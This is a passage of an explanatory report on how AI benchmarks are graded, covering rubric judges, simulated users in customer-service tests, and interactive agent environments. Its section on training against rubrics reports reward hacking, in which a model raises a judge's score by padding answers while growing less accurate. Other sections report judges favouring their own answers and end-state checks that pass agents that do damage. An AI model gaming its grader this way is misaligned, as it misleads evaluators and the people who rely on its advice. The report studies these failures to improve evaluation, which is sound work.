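The range of scores widened from about 11 points to 28. If these scores are based on the 132 tasks that Artificial Analysis lists for the benchmark, each has a standard error of at most about 4 points. In that case, the top two models are too close to rank, but both are clearly ahead of Grok 4.7. The models from Grok 4.7 down to SWE-2 are also too close to rank.

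Part of the fall in scores comes from stricter grading. A model that meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time would pass 70% of tasks with seven such criteria and 60% of tasks with ten, even if the work were no harder. The lower scores therefore don't show how much harder the tasks have become.

Cognition has a conflict of interest because the benchmark ranks its own model, SWE-2. The new version doesn't appear to favor SWE-2, which dropped from third to sixth. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also stops most outsiders from checking the rubrics. Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its index, which provides some outside check on the scores.

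### Comparing whole pieces of work

Graders can also decide which of two pieces of work is better without using criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each takes an expert an average of about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation then sees the request and two or more unlabeled results, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, and ranks them. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human expert's. In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6% on a subset of 220 tasks.

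An expert who compares two documents can notice an error or an ugly layout that no rubric covers, but this takes a lot of expert time. Each comparison took over an hour, and the team collected nine per task for each model. On 220 tasks, that comes to about 2,000 hours per model. Experts can reuse a rubric for every new model, but to make comparisons they must look at each new piece of work.

The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They may have recognized some models despite the missing labels, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also used language models to compare GDPval results, and found that three small judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time.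 That shows some consistency, but judges who agree can still be wrong.

### How closely judges match experts

The largest check of a rubric judge compares GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing a reply with one criterion. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common one. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always chose "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

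The result seems reproducible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But physicians disagree with each other on 22.5% of cases, so any single verdict from GPT-4.1 is still quite uncertain.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked important context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Clearer test conversations could therefore reduce disagreement a little, but they found that most of it was specific to the case and hard to predict.

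The check also leaves out most of HealthBench's criteria. It covers 34 that physicians had agreed on and that many conversations share. In the sample used for *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of criteria each applied to only one conversation. GPT-4.1 may judge these single-conversation criteria more accurately because they name specific facts, or less accurately because some require detailed medical knowledge.

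Two judges can be about equally accurate and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, close to GPT-4.1's, but Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The size of the difference depended on the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not make the two sets of scores comparable. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, all the judges tested were stricter than the physicians. A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the report names the judge, and comparisons between models need to use the same judge.

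For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues graded five replication attempts by hand and tested several AI judges against those grades. The cheapest, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 0.59, not far above the 0.49 for random guessing. o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66 per paper, and o1 scored 0.84 at $830. Human grading took tens of hours per paper. A judge that scores about 0.83 is accurate enough for a rough average over thousands of requirements, but its grade on any single requirement is much less reliable.

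Better grading methods can help. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time and reasoned explicitly, though even widely used judges struggled with hard cases. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health advice with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The improvement was large, but the baseline method was much vaguer than HealthBench's.

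### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge may also favor particular models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this first on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. It compared how often judges wrongly marked failed criteria as met in their own answers and in answers from unrelated models.

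On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own answers. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares small error rates. It might also be inflated because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8.

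A program can't check HealthBench's criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference and corrected for each judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high, and two larger Gemma models 8 and 6 points too high. GPT-5 scored itself almost 5 points too high, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. But GPT-5 did not favor OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Llama models did not strongly favor themselves. The bias was larger for negative criteria, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than for accuracy.

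Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop model judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias. Seven of the judges still favored their own answers when the researchers removed the rubric.

Panels of judges work better than single judges. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its individual members and less biased, though some bias remained. *JHealthBench-L* uses a cheaper safeguard. If the judge and a tested model come from the same developer, it also reports the model's rank under a second judge. Readers can then see whether the ranking depends on the judge's bias, although the bias remains.

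*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges also favor wordy answers and, when comparing answers, favor some because of their position. Rubric grading avoids position bias because the judge sees only one answer at a time, but it can make length bias worse because a longer answer has more chances to include something on the rubric.

### Errors that a rubric misses

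Even a perfect judge can only check what the rubric covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with answers by OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.61 on a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations. Another model then added a single medical error to each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

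Most often, the score did not change. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and HealthBench reached only 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' real chats, was close to chance. It has only about two criteria per conversation, so most errors fall outside its rubrics. Two other judges also produced mostly ties, which suggests the main problem is the criteria.

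The original answers may have already contained errors, and the planted errors may differ from those models make naturally. Still, wrong doses, which the reviewers agreed were serious, were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a reply might fail to recommend urgent care, but cannot foresee every number a model might get wrong.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added criteria for the types of error they had planted, which caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors. But these criteria told the judge what to look for, and the judge often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Second, for pairs where the rubric had given both answers the same score, they had a program search for evidence on each claim. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55%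 of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct. Until someone checks them, the method is more useful for choosing answers for a clinician to review than for scoring.

The wording of a criterion can also shift scores. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional ask for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and a reply satisfies one of its three parts. The reply earns 6 points if one part is enough and none if all are required. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria into separate items, so this reply would earn 2 points either way. On the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by 19.

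Across the whole test, splitting both types lowered scores by at most 3 points and left the ranking of six models unchanged. The problem therefore matters more when reading the score as an absolute measure than when comparing models. Splitting isn't always right, since a physician may have meant any one of three safe options to earn full credit.

### Training models against rubrics

These flaws become more serious when developers use rubrics for training. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method works for tasks without an answer key. But *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge's score reflects its biases as well as the quality of the answer, so training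 can raise the score by improving the answer or by exploiting those biases.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores for the model kept rising, while scores from a panel of three frontier models leveled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For a third of all wrongly credited criteria, the judge had accepted an answer that covered only some of the criterion's parts, so splitting criteria could also make judging more accurate.

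A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the problem. In medicine, the share of rejected criteria did not grow and stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving and reached 0.316.

But a higher score didn't mean better answers. The panel compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained version on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged overall quality without one. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. Comparisons on HealthBench showed the same pattern.

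The rubrics' contents are a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material. On HealthBench the shares were 76% and 23%. A model can raise its score on such a rubric by adding facts and warnings. The trained model's answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

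All of these verdicts came from language models, so human experts might disagree with them. The finding also rests on one small model, and frontier developers may use better rubrics and more safeguards. A bias toward long answers can't explain the result, because the panel preferred the shorter answers when it had no rubric. If a developer trained a model on rubrics similar to HealthBench's, the finding is still a good reason to doubt that a higher HealthBench score reflects better medical advice.

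Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On the hard part of HealthBench, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell. They argue that a fixed bias could make the stronger judge's scores too low, but would not make them start to fall while the training judge's kept rising. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's bias could still change as the answers change.

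Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Late in training, this raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 3 points on HealthBench and 7 points on a science test. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On the science test, they fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with about 22 without the remedy.

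Developers can also stop training before the decline begins. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer with the rubric in view, and based a measure on how likely it was to write those same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop without running a panel.

Benchmark designers can't control how developers train their models, but they can keep the rubrics private, as Cognition does, and grade with a judge that developers are unlikely to have trained against. Neither measure helps if the rubric mainly rewards adding material. To fix that, designers need criteria that penalize errors and padding, and occasional comparisons by experts who don't use the rubric.

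## What do multi-turn tests with simulated users add?

Most of the tests described so far give a model everything it needs at the start. Real users often leave out details, add requirements later or change their minds. A model then has to keep track of earlier instructions, ask for missing information and recover if its first attempt was wrong. Testing any of this takes several turns, so something has to play the user.

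### From fixed scripts to simulated users

Each MT-Bench conversation has two questions, and the second builds on the first. An LLM judge grades the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong LLM judges agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reported that by January 2025 frontier models had near-perfect scores on existing multi-turn tests. The paper's own benchmark has four kinds of conversation in which a model must follow instructions, find the relevant parts of the exchange and reason about them at the same time. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%.

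Both tests use user messages written in advance. These messages won't answer a question from the model, such as which size the customer wants. Newer tests therefore use a simulated user, a second language model whose messages depend on the tested model's latest reply.

### Instructions in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to measure how much the conversation itself lowers a model's score. The researchers split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One original problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate, one at a time. If the melting rate comes last, the model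 may already have answered three hours and must then correct this to five.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. At each turn, it picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it. The tested model can answer at any turn, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. This rule favors the tested model because it can get several tries.

Even so, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than with the full instruction. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90% would become about 55%. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

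Splitting the instructions also revealed differences that the original items no longer showed. When writing commands for other software, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 95% and 99% with full instructions. When they received the same instructions in pieces, Command A scored 72%, Gemini 36% and Claude 33%.

Laban and colleagues divide the performance loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They ran ten conversations per instruction and defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that models mainly become less consistent.

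That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in either two or eight of ten conversations therefore has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall from ten successes to two would count entirely as greater unreliability, though many people would call it a loss of ability. The result does show that models could usually still solve a task in some of the conversations.

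The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. In a further test that supports this explanation, the user restated everything in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when given the full instruction with no earlier conversation.

The newest models in the experiment date from early 2025, so it is unclear whether the frontier models of late 2026 still lose as much. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because it comes from misreading what the user wants. It proposes adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap, using only the model's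 own single-turn behavior as the source of correct answers. It tested five models, including the small Llama-3.1-8B. If this training works on small models, frontier developers may well have closed much of the gap too, but confirming that would require rerunning the experiment.

### τ-bench, a test of customer service

The simulated user in that experiment only provides information. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the customer-service AI company Sierra, also requires the tested agent to act on a customer's behalf while following company rules. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

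In one shop task, GPT-4 follows a private instruction to play a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

The agent sees only her messages, a policy document and the tools it can use to read or change the shop's database. Under the policy, customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to explain the choice and work out the savings. The conversation continues until the customer ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions. A program then compares the database with the expected result, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent passes only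 if both checks succeed.

This method needs no LLM judge and accepts any wording. But it can pass an agent that broke a rule, for example by processing the return before the customer confirmed it. It also requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, which is hard to guarantee. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

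The airline and shop tasks also test different things. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's score fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks. Most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o solved apparently required only common sense.

### pass^k, or success every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request many times, and it can have a good average and still be seriously inconsistent. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, a common measure in programming tests, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

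If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | Average success | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
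| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 68% | 56% | 51% |

The first agent's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The second agent's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁸, or about 0.51. A company could safely give the second agent the half of the tasks it always completes, if the company could identify them, but it couldn't rely on the first agent for any task.

In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61% on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

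### Customers who can act

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom test in which both the agent and the simulated user have tools. For example, the agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but only the user can switch off airplane mode on the simulated phone.

A program builds the tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that fix it and a check that the fix worked. The program produced 2,285 tasks, and the test uses 114 of them.

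The researchers also ran a version with no user, in which the agent controlled all the tools itself. GPT-4.1 scored about 18 points higher in this version and o4-mini about 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty came from having to work through a user.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added banking tasks in which an agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of them. Even when it received exactly the documents it needed, the success rate was 40%.

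### Errors by the simulated user

If the simulated customer asks for the wrong thing, the agent fails the task. Barres and colleagues read 200 conversations and found simulator errors that made success impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail conversations and 6% of the telecom conversations. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated user's tools, which limit what the simulator can do and show it the real state of the phone.

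These errors lower the highest score an agent can reach, especially on pass^k. With a 12% rate of fatal errors, a perfect agent would score 88% on average. If the errors are independent, its pass^8 would be only 36% (0.88⁸).

A simulator can also make a task easier than its designers intended. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. A grading model checked whether each simulated user had followed its instructions, such as withholding information until the agent asked for it.

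| Simulated user | GPT-5.5's average score | Conversations in which the user followed all its instructions | Cost of the user per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
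| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

GPT-5.5's average score varied by 15 points depending on which simulated user played the customer, and by 30 points on the shop tasks alone. Each pairing had only one run per task, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The agent's score is also a poor measure of the simulator's quality. GPT-5.5 scored almost as well with Qwen simulating the user as with Gemini, though Qwen broke its instructions nearly three times as often, most commonly by giving information too early. These early disclosures hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call and still received the same credit.

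The grading model missed some errors. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to take a required action, yet the grading model passed 23 of these on every criterion. Simulated users may therefore have followed their instructions in a smaller share of conversations than the table shows.

### Simulated users and real people

A simulator can follow its instructions and still not behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

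Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, tending to give more information at once and complain less. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators are also persistent. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench instructs its simulated user to end the conversation only once its goal is met, whereas a real customer may give up.

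Zhou and colleagues also found that people thought 71% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The database check may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids or a change that the agent promised but never made.

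The gap between simulated and real users also depends on the task and the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. With American participants it averaged 45%, a seemingly small difference.

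But on tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Part of the first difference is probably due to chance, since the researchers picked those tasks because all five simulated runs had failed.

The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its average success rate with simulated users was 50%, which was accurate for the first group but 11 points too high for the second.

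Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the user for 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people. A simulator's mistake is a fault in the test, but a good agent should handle many of the mistakes people make. Removing all user errors would therefore make a test less realistic.

These differences have no simple correction. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, most simulators inflated scores, but four models trained to imitate users lowered them, apparently because they were bad at following the task instructions. When the team prompted GPT-5 mini to act more like the human participants, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell.

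All three studies mainly varied the user and kept the agent the same. They show that an agent's score depends on the simulator, but they don't show whether the ranking of agents does too. If an easy customer helps every agent equally, the ranking will stay the same. It could change if some agents rarely ask questions and so benefit more from a customer who volunteers everything. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

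### Scripts or free conversation

A script avoids many of these problems. Every model gets the same messages, so evaluators can compare models item by item and repeat the test later. But a script can't reward a model for asking a good question, because the next message is the same whatever the model asks.

Free conversation can reward this, but its results depend more on chance. Reducing the models' randomness helps only a little. When Laban and colleagues set it to the minimum for both the user and GPT-4o, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points in conversation, compared with 3 points with a full instruction. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs, and each run costs more because they pay for the simulated user as well as the agent.

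Laban and colleagues use a helpful compromise: they fix the information the user has but leave its order and wording free. The telecom test uses another, letting the simulated phone determine what the user sees. With either approach, evaluators need to keep the same simulator and name it in their results, because changing it can shift scores more than a new model does.

### Which of these tests have saturated?

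The multi-turn tests in use before MultiChallenge had saturated by early 2025. It is unclear how much room MultiChallenge itself still has.

Models saturated the telecom test in about a year. In June 2025, the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard now lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%, a difference of less than one task. A score of 99% would be practically impossible if 6% of conversations still contained a fatal simulator error, so either simulators have improved or the original estimate, based on three of 50 conversations, was too high.

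Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom test with the banking one in June 2026 to better separate frontier models. In August it adopted a new version of the banking test, which it says fixed grading errors in conversations where the agent recovered from a bad path. Such recovery is one of the main things a multi-turn test should measure.

Artificial Analysis dropped the banking test from its index in September. It said the overall revision aimed to reduce saturation and add more private test sets, but models still had room to improve on the banking test. In Jain and Sandhu's study, GPT-5.5 scored between 41% and 46% on it, whichever model played the customer. That narrow range suggests the difficulty comes mostly from the documents, not the conversation.

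Spoken conversation is still much harder for models than text. Sierra's voice test adds background noise, accents, interruptions and poor phone lines to the older tasks. In March 2026, voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved 26% to 38% of the tasks under these conditions, while text agents that reason before replying solved about 85%. *τ-Voice* attributes 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents, so simulator errors can explain only a small part of the gap.

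## How do interactive environments measure ability, and how do they fail?

In τ-bench, an agent's actions change a shop's database, and a program checks the result. Other tests apply the same idea to whole computers, games and freelance projects. Each action affects what the agent can see and do next, so these tests can show whether an agent explores, notices its mistakes and corrects them. They also have many more parts than a set of questions, and a fault in any part can change the score.

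### The loop of observation and action

In an interactive test, the environment sends the agent an observation, such as the output of a command. The agent chooses an action, which changes the state of the environment, and the environment sends a new observation. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, declares the work finished or hits a limit on time, steps or money.

Suppose an agent has to fix a broken program on a Linux computer. It tries to build the program, reads an error about a missing library, installs the library and tries again. The build succeeds, but the program crashes on one input, so the agent edits the code. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines terminal agents by this kind of loop, in which most progress comes from running commands and reading text output on a computer that keeps its state between commands.

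Most of these tests grade the end state. In the example, a program would check whether the repaired software builds and gives the right outputs. As in τ-bench, any route to the goal earns credit, even if it does damage, so an agent that deleted someone's files to free up space would still pass. AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office-software tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, therefore gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a safety rule, even if it meets every objective.

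### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests command-line work such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with the necessary files), a set of tests and a reference solution. When the agent stops, the tests check the container, and the agent passes or fails.

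The first version of Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks and came out in May 2025, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 2.0 followed that November with 89 tasks, which the designers chose so that frontier models would score below 50%. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 21.1%.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. Its maintainers removed eight, including two that all the latest models had solved in five out of five attempts. They say the test still leaves plenty of room for improvement, and they plan to keep adding, repairing and removing tasks. When the first digit of the version number changes, users need to run the agents again, so scores on 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable. If only the second digit changes, they can regrade saved work, and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

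### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They also tested the games with a million random moves to make sure that a player could not beat any level after the first by luck alone.

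The score measures how efficiently a player learns a game and wins it. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. The score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

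Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. An agent completes the first four levels in 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions, and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0)/15 = 27%

The agent's low score gives a poor idea of how far it got. It completed 80% of the levels, but it was inefficient on the heavily weighted ones and missed the last level.

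### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten human testers finished it. The baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, so a score of 100% matches the performance of a typical successful player, and an average member of the public would score lower.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that this method guarantees a high human score, heavily punishes anything below it and hides superhuman performance. The first part of the objection is a good reason not to read "humans score 100%" as a finding about people in general. It matters less for comparing models, since they all face the same baseline. The third part has become more important as models have improved. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but a total score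 that stops at 100% can't show how much better it was.

It is also unclear how much of the test's difficulty came from the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on the private games at launch. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and the same model cleared every level. The comparison is loose because the public games are easier, some of the spatial logic did not carry over, and clearing a level is a lower standard than clearing it efficiently.

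The ARC Prize Foundation argues that models could read the grids, citing Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it had a custom scaffold. Whether or not the foundation is right, the launch scores understated how well models could work out the rules.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page.

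The freelance projects are too varied for a program to grade, so human evaluators compare an agent's work on each one with what a paid professional delivered, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The table shows the best scores on this index and on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for its private games with the Foundation's standard scaffold.

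| Date | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | not yet released | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | 0.5% | — |
| July 2026 | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| August 2026 | 30.2% | — |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | — |
| November–December 2026 | 81.2% | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July figure for the Remote Labor Index, which is for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported the 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Part of the rise may be due to scaffolding, since the Center for AI Safety gave the July models stronger scaffolds than it had used before.

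The index was at first too hard to rank systems usefully. Four of the early systems completed three, five, six and seven of the 240 projects, for scores between 1.25% and 2.92%. The index became more informative as scores moved toward the middle of the scale. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 50, a gap of almost five standard errors. But difficulty alone has only delayed saturation. Models moved through the low scores in about a year, and another gain as large as the one since July, measured in logits, would take the best score above 70%.

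Even a score near 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but they note that the projects are well defined and self-contained. Much professional work involves finding out what the client needs, and someone had already done that for these projects.

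### A checklist for agent tests

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives designers a checklist in three parts: task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A test lacks task validity if an agent without the ability it is meant to measure can complete the task, or if an agent with that ability cannot. It lacks outcome validity if it passes an agent that did not complete the task or fails one that did.

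| Condition | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A broken environment stops an able agent | Too low |
| Task validity | A shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability | Too high |
| Outcome validity | The tests reject correct work | Too low |
| Outcome validity | The tests accept wrong work | Too high |

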